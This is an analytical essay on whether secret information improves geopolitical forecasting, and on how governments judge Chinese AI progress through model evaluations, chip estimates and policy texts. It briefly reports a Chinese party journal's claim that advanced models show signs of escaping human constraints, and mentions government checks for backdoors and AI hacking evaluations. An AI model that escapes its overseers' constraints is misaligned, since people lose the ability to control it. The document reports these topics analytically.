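From 2010 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for a forecasting tournament. It chose five university and industry teams, according to *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, a Good Authority article by researchers who took part. The teams collected people's estimates of the chances of world events and competed to find the best way of combining them. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It taught its forecasters to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and put some of them in teams. Each year it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters".

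Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance that a country will test a nuclear weapon by December scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't.

- If the test happens, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
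- If it doesn't, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.
- Had she said 50 percent, she would have scored 0.25 either way.

The rule rewards honest forecasts. If she thinks the chance is 70 percent and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, her expected score is 0.30, which is worse. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

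### Where the 30 percent came from

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. People still cite this claim as proof that amateurs forecast better than intelligence professionals.

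These analysts were using a prediction market on the government's classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes its history. Traders bought and sold shares that paid out if an event happened, so a share paying one point and trading at 0.60 implied a 60 percent chance. They traded in points because money might have created conflicts of interest. The market opened in 2010, and about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it.

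Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method scored 0.15 and the market scored 0.23 (lower is better), a 34.7 percent advantage for the project. People usually cite their unpublished paper to support the famous claim, but Ignatius can't have relied on the finished version. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared.

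The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, so the study didn't compare analysts with superforecasters alone. A 2017 article by the project's researchers described the result as a victory for superforecasters, but the company has since confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, originally made the same mistake and corrected it after readers objected.

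### Pooling and access

The winning method averaged the selected forecasters' latest probabilities, giving more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and certain test scores. Then it pushed the average towards 0 or 100 percent.

That last step sounds like cheating, but there is a reason for it. If three people each have a different piece of evidence and each arrives at 70 percent, someone who had all three pieces would be more confident than any of them. One common formula turns a probability *p* into

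*p*ᵃ ÷ (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, 70 percent becomes 84 percent. If events of that sort really do happen 84 percent of the time, the expected Brier score falls from 0.152 to 0.131, an improvement of about 14 percent. Nobody has learned anything new.

Goldstein's other comparisons show that the outsiders' results depended heavily on how researchers combined their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The outsiders won by a third only when researchers pooled their forecasts with a different method. Nobody tried that method on the analysts' forecasts, which might have improved just as much.

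The gap probably reflects more than the superiority of polls over markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), a study from the same tournament, found that choosing an elite crowd made more difference than choosing between a market and a poll. Since the winning method favoured people with good records, some of its lead probably came from finding talent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) credit better forecasts to several factors separate from access to secrets, including better forecasters, training, statistics and finer scales for expressing uncertainty.

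Other differences complicate the comparison. The outsiders received gift cards worth $150 for a year's work, while the analysts fitted trading around their jobs. A market needs many active traders, and a classified market can't recruit the public. The scoring may also have helped the outsiders a little. The tournament averaged a forecaster's score over the days a question stayed open, so today's forecast counts for more if the question closes soon. A question like "Will the president resign by June?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so forecasters gain by leaning towards yes. The market traders had no such incentive.

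The fairest comparison is between the two markets, because both used the same design, and they were roughly equally accurate. Access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage on those 139 questions. This is a weaker claim than "amateurs beat spies", but it is still surprising given how much governments spend on secrets.

This finding may not extend to the questions on which secrets matter most. A tournament needs answers that will become public, and the classified market normally settled its questions using outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. A tournament could ask whether a Chinese laboratory will release a model by March, but not how many restricted chips it has in a warehouse, just as newspapers could never have settled how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had in 1961. The results also don't show how well specialists forecast in their own fields. Christian Ruhl, who has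 written on forecasting for the University of Pennsylvania, notes in a comment on Arb's review that the traders might have included an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble. Much of the data is still classified, so outsiders can't check.

### Intelligence reports against the market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the classified market with the agencies' own written reports. Everyone involved had access to secrets, so the study bears on expertise and pooling. They drew 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014, each the consensus of leading experts from several agencies. Scoring requires numerical probabilities, but the reports contained phrases like "we cannot rule out", so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probabilities they seemed to imply.

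On average, the market's probabilities were off by 0.302, and those the readers inferred from the reports were off by 0.416. The reports seemed to predict far too many events. The readers took them to rate 24 events at roughly 70 percent, and eight of those happened. The market did no better in that range, where four of its 15 events happened.

The traders had the advantage of later news, because each question reached the market 13 to 237 days after the report came out. Stastny and Lehner argue that this doesn't explain the result, since the market's lead was smallest on the questions with the longest delays. The readers' second estimates, which allowed for recent events, were only slightly better.

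David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, was unconvinced. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), he looked at the five readers' own forecasts, which the original paper had not compared with the market's. These are the mean Brier scores.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
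| The same, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone matched a market with thousands of participants. Mandel thought that the readers' own opinions had influenced their interpretations, and that guessing what someone else meant had added noise. The best reader scored 0.145 and the worst 0.362, so the same report could look accurate or inaccurate depending on who read it.

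*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) argues that readers' opinions can correlate with their interpretations even without bias. If someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month and then accurately copies out a weather site's forecasts, the two lists will still correlate, because July is hotter than January. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's opinions with the other readers' interpretations as well as the reader's own. The average correlation was 0.43 within readers and 0.26 between them, from which they estimated that bias accounted for about 12 percent of the variation.

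They are probably right about the bias, but that doesn't support the claim for crowds, because the readers' own forecasts were as good as the market's however well or badly they interpreted the reports. The study does show clearly that the reports were hard to interpret. Two or more readers answered each of 83 questions, and on 22 of these their interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. A minister who reads that a Chinese breakthrough "cannot be ruled out" may find it similarly hard to tell how likely the breakthrough is.

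Mandel proposed a cleaner test in which some analysts would answer a set of questions in the usual way, using either the agencies' seven approved phrases for likelihood or plain numbers, while others traded on the same questions. He wrote that running it would not be difficult, except that agencies rarely allow such tests.

### The Canadian record

From March 2005 to December 2011, the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials, attached numerical probabilities to its forecasts in the internal versions of its reports. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes had outside experts determine the outcomes and scored 1,514 of the forecasts.

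The 15 analysts were very accurate, with 94 percent of their forecasts on the right side of 50 percent. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the overall rate at which the events occurred would have scored 0.24. Some forecasts were too vague to score and others had no number. When Mandel and Barnes counted these as half-right or as fifty-fifty guesses, the mean score rose to at most 0.097.

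If anything, the analysts were too cautious, especially on hard and important questions. Mandel and Barnes applied the same formula for pushing probabilities towards the extremes, and worked out a simple conversion in which, for example, a stated 75 percent became 90 percent. This cut the average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened, from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

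Some of these forecasts were surely easy. One gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most newspaper readers might have said the same. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013, and found no support for the idea that the good results came mainly from easy topics. The analysts were as accurate on the key judgements at the start of a report as elsewhere. But nobody without access to secret information answered the same questions, so the Canadian record can't show how much that information contributed.

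The study is more informative about experience. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Given one of each, seniors would have rated the event that happened as more likely about 95 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for juniors. Analysts usually counted as senior after more than four years in the unit, but long experience of working or travelling in the region could also count. Both groups worked in the same division and presumably saw much the same secret material, so the gap probably reflects knowledge or practice, though it could also come from weaker forecasters leaving before they became senior.

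Few agencies could produce figures like these. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American intelligence agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many staff resist such checks and would rather have colleagues critically review their work.

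Accurate forecasts also went largely unused. No office agreed to run the classified market permanently, and its funding ran out in 2020. One official guessed that between 10 and 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals who knew the forecasting projects what would have helped such tools last. Sixty percent of the answers mentioned bureaucratic politics and 56 percent decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, but only 8 percent difficulty of use. The officials who filtered out pessimistic analysis of Vietnam might also have ignored numerical forecasts, had they received any.

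### What a secret label does to a reader

Secret information could do harm if people trust it too much. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran three experiments on this at the University of Colorado. Their paper, *The Secrecy Heuristic*, is named for the mental shortcut of judging information to be good because it is secret.

In the first experiment, people recommending which foreign political candidate to favour gave more weight to secret information than to public information. The second used two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, which took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. Both had been released under the Freedom of Information Act, but the researchers randomly chose one to describe as previously classified and told people the other had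 always been public. The researchers, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, reported that most people thought the paper labelled "classified" was more accurate and better reasoned. In the third, people rated a National Security Council paper more highly when they believed it was secret, and they also thought better of other people's decisions when these were based on secret information.

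The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels must have caused the difference. But "most people" is too loose a measure to show how much a label increases trust. There also seems to be no direct replication. The closest later work is on how secrecy affects public support for the use of force. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), for instance, used two survey experiments to argue that statements from unnamed officials can raise support for military action by suggesting that it will succeed.

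The shortcut is sometimes reasonable. Governments pay a great deal for some secrets, and officials may write more frankly when they don't expect publication, so a reader with no other evidence might sensibly favour the classified paper. But when better evidence is available, the shortcut can mislead. An analyst who has a Chinese laboratory's published model weights can test the model herself, and she should trust the result over an intercepted boast about it. People who handle secret reports every day may have learned how bad some of them are, or may have come to rely on them. The experiments don't show which, because they tested how people respond to a label, not how analysts work. Ruhl suspects that the bias could make a classified crowd less accurate. This is one of several possible explanations for the tie between the two markets, and nobody has separated it from the others.

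### What specialists add

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is usually cited for the view that area expertise hardly improves forecasts. He asked experts to forecast political events inside and outside their own fields, and found that specialists barely outscored non-specialists. Years of experience made no difference. The experts who did best tended to draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, but simple statistical models still beat them easily.

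According to Arb's review, the "dilettantes" in Tetlock's book were people with doctorates forecasting outside their precise area, which he explains only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse. So the finding is that a trained specialist on Africa who keeps up with the news can forecast Chinese politics nearly as well as a China specialist. This weakens the case for area experts, and it means that wrongly excluding one does less harm if the government wants only a probability. It doesn't show that any member of the public who follows the news could do as well.

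Arb's reviewers found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with skilled generalists. In the best of them, on health, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In an unpublished extension, the forecasters did around 3 percent better. The Canadian analysts were specialists, and their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best of Tetlock's experts. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison proves little, but Mandel and Barnes plausibly suggest that their analysts did better because they had to defend each judgement to a manager and sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous.

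A forecasting tournament also starts after experts have done much of their work, because someone has already decided what to ask. All 99 of Stastny and Lehner's questions came from reports in which experts had chosen which issues deserved concern. A crowd could easily have been asked whether Khrushchev would seek Stalin's old title, as Myron Rush forecast, but only after Rush had noticed a misprinted telegram and wondered about it.

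Experts also supply facts, which can be useful even when the experts' conclusions are wrong. In 37 cases, Stastny and Lehner's readers moved their own forecast away from the report's after reading it, and in 32 of those cases they became more accurate. One reader began at 60 percent, took the report to imply 75 percent and then went down to 25 percent. The readers had evidently used the experts' account of a country to reject the experts' prediction.

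A third difficulty is that the Brier score treats every question alike. Suppose one of 20 possible crises will happen. A generalist gives each a 5 percent chance and averages 0.0475. A specialist gives five of them, including the real one, a 50 percent chance and the rest 5 percent. She averages about 0.064, which is worse, though only she gave any warning. A government that could prepare cheaply for all five would prefer the specialist. One that would respond by building missiles might not, since false alarms are also expensive.

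### Experts, forecasters and AI

Arb's reviewers thought specialist knowledge might help in forecasting AI, because predicting what a larger model will be able to do requires some understanding of how models improve. They were only 40 percent confident in this. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) gives their view some support. In 2021 an AI researcher commissioned forecasts of how well models would do on two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of general academic knowledge. Models improved much faster in the first year than the forecasts predicted. The researcher admits that experts, himself included, also underestimated progress.

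In a June 2023 comparison, he and the public forecasting site Metaculus did best. AI experts from a separate competition came next, followed by superforecasters from the same competition, and the professional forecasters he had hired came last. The sample is small, with two tests over a couple of years, and he was scoring his own forecasts along with the others. But the results suggest that skilled generalists can't forecast everything well. Base rates are a poor guide when a technology is advancing faster than any before it.

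AI models have also become good forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models were less accurate than top human forecasters, though perhaps as accurate as the average person on a forecasting site. The models did worse when asked to give their predictions as a story, even when given the same news articles. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that models had matched superforecasters.

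Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what part of that result means. On some questions in the institute's benchmark, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market. Dominus recalculated the scores in August and found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. The two may therefore be level on those questions because both stay close to a price anyone can look up. That is a fair complaint about the test, but it applies as much to the humans as to the machines.

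If software that reads the news can forecast as well as the best human generalists, a government has less reason to recruit generalists, and specialists' other contributions matter more. Specialists can learn things that aren't in the news, such as what a classmate in a Beijing laboratory says over dinner. They can also suggest which events to forecast, since a model can't forecast an event that nobody has thought to ask about.

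Software also makes it easier to test how much secret information improves forecasts. An agency could give one model a few hundred questions, first with only public sources and then with the classified file added, and compare the Brier scores. This would hold the forecaster's skill, effort and method of pooling constant, which no comparison of analysts with outsiders has done. No agency seems to have published such a test. It would still leave out anything that never becomes public, and researchers would have to keep the wording identical because a change of format easily disrupted the 2025 models' performance.

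## How governments assess Chinese AI today

Forecasting experiments need questions whose answers eventually become public. Some recent judgements about Chinese AI can also be checked, at least in part, against information that later became public. We can also see how much each judgement depended on secret information, on reading Chinese or on technical skill.

### Who does the work

In the United States, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies study Chinese AI partly from secret sources. Their analysts need clearances, and the agencies don't publish how many work on the subject or how many read Chinese. The public mostly sees brief conclusions, such as the judgement that China wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, which was used against the mechanical engineer in his clearance case.

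The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main body that tests Chinese models in public. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since changed its name again. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The evaluations discussed below were all published under the name CAISI.

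NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the duties of the renamed centre. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI that may threaten national security, assesses the abilities of "adversary" systems and looks for backdoors in them. It also works with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Unclassified testing does not in principle require a clearance, but there seem to be no public figures on how many staff the centre has, which languages they speak or how many hold clearances.

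Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body with more than 100 technical staff, is more open about vetting. In its job advertisements, it has asked for basic pre-employment checks and stated a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. Only some posts require stricter vetting.

Many of the best-known assessments come from people with no clearance. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, tests models and estimates how much computing power companies have. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates Chinese policy documents, and newsletters such as ChinAI and ChinaTalk translate interviews and essays. Until the end of 2013, the US government sold its translations of the foreign press to libraries through a successor to the service that had employed Myron Rush. It then closed the service to the public, so outsiders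 probably now redo a lot of translation that officials have already done.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as o1, OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the sell-off came from DeepSeek's report that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, a tiny fraction of what investors thought American companies had to spend.

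DeepSeek surprised investors, but people who followed Chinese AI already knew it well. The Financial Times had written about the AI work of the hedge fund behind DeepSeek in June 2024. That November, ChinaTalk published a translated interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said money had never been a problem for his company but the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China was. DeepSeek had also published papers in English about its models.

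President Trump, a week into his second term, called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Howard Lutnick, then awaiting confirmation as commerce secretary, told senators that the company had stolen American technology. The White House said that the National Security Council was looking into the implications. These statements don't show what analysts had told their superiors beforehand. Politicians in the past overlooked the CIA's published warnings about Soviet growth, so politicians' surprise in 2025 is weak evidence that the agencies had missed DeepSeek.

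Anyone could understand DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure by reading its paper carefully, without secret information. The company had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. In the same passage, it warned that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, so readers in December 2024 could tell that DeepSeek had not built a leading laboratory for $5.6 million.

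Well-informed Americans had previously underestimated China's progress in AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead. By November he said China had caught up remarkably fast.

Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, gave one of the better estimates in the week of the panic. He wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that it had cost less, but that the difference was much smaller than the headlines claimed. Amodei was arguing for strict export controls, which would hold back his Chinese competitors, but his estimate has held up. NIST's first published evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, found them behind the best American ones. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's newest model about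 eight months behind.

The people who could have explained DeepSeek to officials had no clearances, but they had published what they knew, so vetting can't have kept that information from the government. If the government had employed more staff who followed Chinese laboratories full time, someone might have been ready to explain the reported $5.6 million training cost as soon as it made news.

### Huawei's chips

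Estimates of Huawei's chip output have differed far more than estimates of the quality of Chinese AI models, which outsiders can often download and test. Huawei designs the Ascend chips that China hopes will replace Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated about 805,000. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei's plans allowed for up to a million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026.

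Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's main chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, combined two of them. SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 of the 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B, which has one die, so its estimate implied

653,000 × 2 + 152,000 = 1,458,000 dies.

Kessler's 200,000 chips would need at most 400,000 dies. Huawei may have had the rest in stock. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei. Both estimates could be roughly right if Kessler meant only what Chinese factories could newly make and SemiAnalysis also counted chips assembled from Taiwanese dies. This is a guess, because Kessler did not explain how the department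 reached its total.

Huawei does not publish its output, so these estimates cannot be checked against public figures. The people giving them also had reasons to favor a particular answer. Kessler was responsible for the export controls, and a low figure suggested they were working. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted permission to sell more chips in China and called Huawei a formidable competitor.

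Estimating Huawei's chip output, like counting Soviet missiles, depends on physical facts that a rival is hiding. Outsiders can still learn a lot. Engineers at a Canadian company took apart one of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and found silicon made in Taiwan. Chinese tenders can show which government offices are buying Ascend chips. But output also depends on yield, the share of dies that work, and few people outside the factories know Huawei's. A government could learn it from a spy or an intercepted message, or an expert might hear it from an engineer over dinner.

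### The gap between models

Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so testers don't have to rely on the companies' claims. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, CAISI ran the model on cloud computers under its own control and gave it nine tests in five fields, including mathematics, software and hacking. It combined the results using a method psychologists developed for school exams.

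The method treats models as students and test problems as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It then converts ability to a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI finds the first American model that reached DeepSeek V4's level, which was GPT-5, released about eight months before DeepSeek V4.

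DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of only two months. V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language. A company can tune a model to well-known tests, and the answers can leak into its training data by accident. An unpublished test avoids both problems. CAISI had also chosen its tests before seeing the results.

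The choice of tests explains how others could report a much smaller gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which put the performance gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but an honest choice of tests can easily produce a gap that small. The gap was two points on CAISI's three mathematics tests, where GPT-5.5 averaged 98 percent and DeepSeek V4 averaged 96, because both were near the top of the scale. It was 35 points on the hacking test, PortBench and a test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 averaged 76 percent and DeepSeek V4 averaged 41.

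In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had released on June 16. CAISI found that it matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

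Britain's institute published its own comparison that month. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, it gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks and found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 level with closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. Later in the year Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

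| Source | Models compared | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews, June 2026 | Leading models | 6 percent |
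| China Daily, October 2026 | Leading models | About 3 percent |

CAISI has an institutional reason to find Chinese models behind, since its duties include securing American dominance of international standards, but its testing looks fair. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent, and it repeated some of the developers' own tests to check that it had set the models up properly. The British and Epoch estimates are also close to CAISI's. Small differences between models still mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a test of writing software exploits in CAISI's July 8 report, and 24 percent on the same test in a joint report with the British two weeks later.

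The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long.

### What downloadable weights show

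CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public website. Anyone who can rent enough chips can do the same, so a graduate student can check a government's claims about a released Chinese model without a clearance, a visa or contacts in China. The applicant in the first section would not need to ask her classmates how good such a model is.

However, the company decides when testers get this access. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, but withheld the weights for eleven days. During that time the British and American governments tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the governments to a few tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so that estimate is less certain than those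 for other models.

The results still showed K3 behind the leading American models at hacking. K3 never took full control of a target program in the governments' tests, while the best hacking models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, though K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. K3's published scores, by contrast, seemed to show that it had caught up with American models that were one to seven weeks old, as scaling01 notes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) also records Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable.

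Weights show what a model can do, but they reveal little about what it cost, what data went into it or what its makers are building next. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, for example, the company reused GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3 and got every improvement from later training, more than doubling its results on tests of exploiting software flaws. An analyst who had GLM-5.2's weights in June could not have predicted that, though someone in the laboratory might have known it was likely. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on safety, because the model was so good at hacking. Some Chinese companies don't release the weights of their strongest models at all. Alibaba, for example, did not release those of Qwen3-Max in 2025.

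### Reading an essay in Qiushi

Testing a model does not reveal what Chinese leaders think about AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about such risks to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

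An official in Washington might take the essay as a sign that China's leaders are frightened and would agree to limits on AI, or she might dismiss it as propaganda. To decide between these interpretations, she would have to read it the way Rush read *Pravda*.

She would start with the outlet. *Qiushi* is the journal of the Party's Central Committee. It comes out twice a month, usually with a text by Xi Jinping at the front, and ranks above almost any ministry's newspaper. Its website also carries articles that don't appear in print. These count for less, so she would check where the essay first ran.

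The author matters as much. Party bodies sometimes publish under collective pen names, and an essay signed with one of those, or by a Politburo member, would suggest that several offices had agreed on its wording. An essay by a professor would show only that the editors thought the argument acceptable. That would still be useful to know, since they are unlikely to print something the leadership rejects, but it would not make the argument policy. The title is a question, so it sounds more like an explanation for officials than an instruction to them.

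Then she would compare the essay with earlier texts to see what is new. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published a new version of its AI governance framework that names "loss of control" as a core risk (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). So the essay's general worry is old. The claim that existing models already show signs of escape, and the mention of human survival, appear to go further.

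Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published a very different warning two months earlier in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. As Martin recounts, Chen listed six risks from AI, the first being that people could use it to spread rumours and stir up hostility, threatening China's political and ideological security. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking was becoming much easier, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. He also criticised American export controls. To Chen, AI *anquan* evidently covers censorship and foreign hackers as well as the behaviour of machines. Most of the leading models are American, so the *Qiushi* essay could also be partly a complaint about the United States.

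Later events can help show which reading is right. If the leadership shares the fear expressed in the essay, similar wording should appear in a speech by Xi or a Politburo statement, and Chinese companies should face new legal duties, such as testing for loss of control before release. China already requires public AI services to pass a security review, so it has a way to impose such a test. If the essay was meant mainly for foreigners, its language should appear mostly in diplomatic documents and in criticism of American companies. The Cyberspace Administration's framework fits the first reading a little better, but it is non-binding guidance.

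Most of this work requires good Chinese, a file of old documents and patience. A friend in Beijing could help by saying whether ministers listen to the author or colleagues regard him as a crank, but the analyst could do much of the work without that information.

### What secret sources add

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Their joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies hid their identity by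 going through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. Outsiders could not have inferred that from a model's weights, and the judgment may rest on secret sources. Much of the agencies' other information probably came from American companies' private but unclassified records. In February 2026 Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges.

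The agencies' most important claim is that distillation is central to these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. If so, American companies could slow Chinese AI considerably by blocking accounts, and the models' test scores overstate what Chinese laboratories can do alone. The amount of distilled data doesn't show whether the claim is true. Billions of tokens are a tiny amount next to the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a small number of good examples late in training can make a large difference. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach much smaller models to reason.

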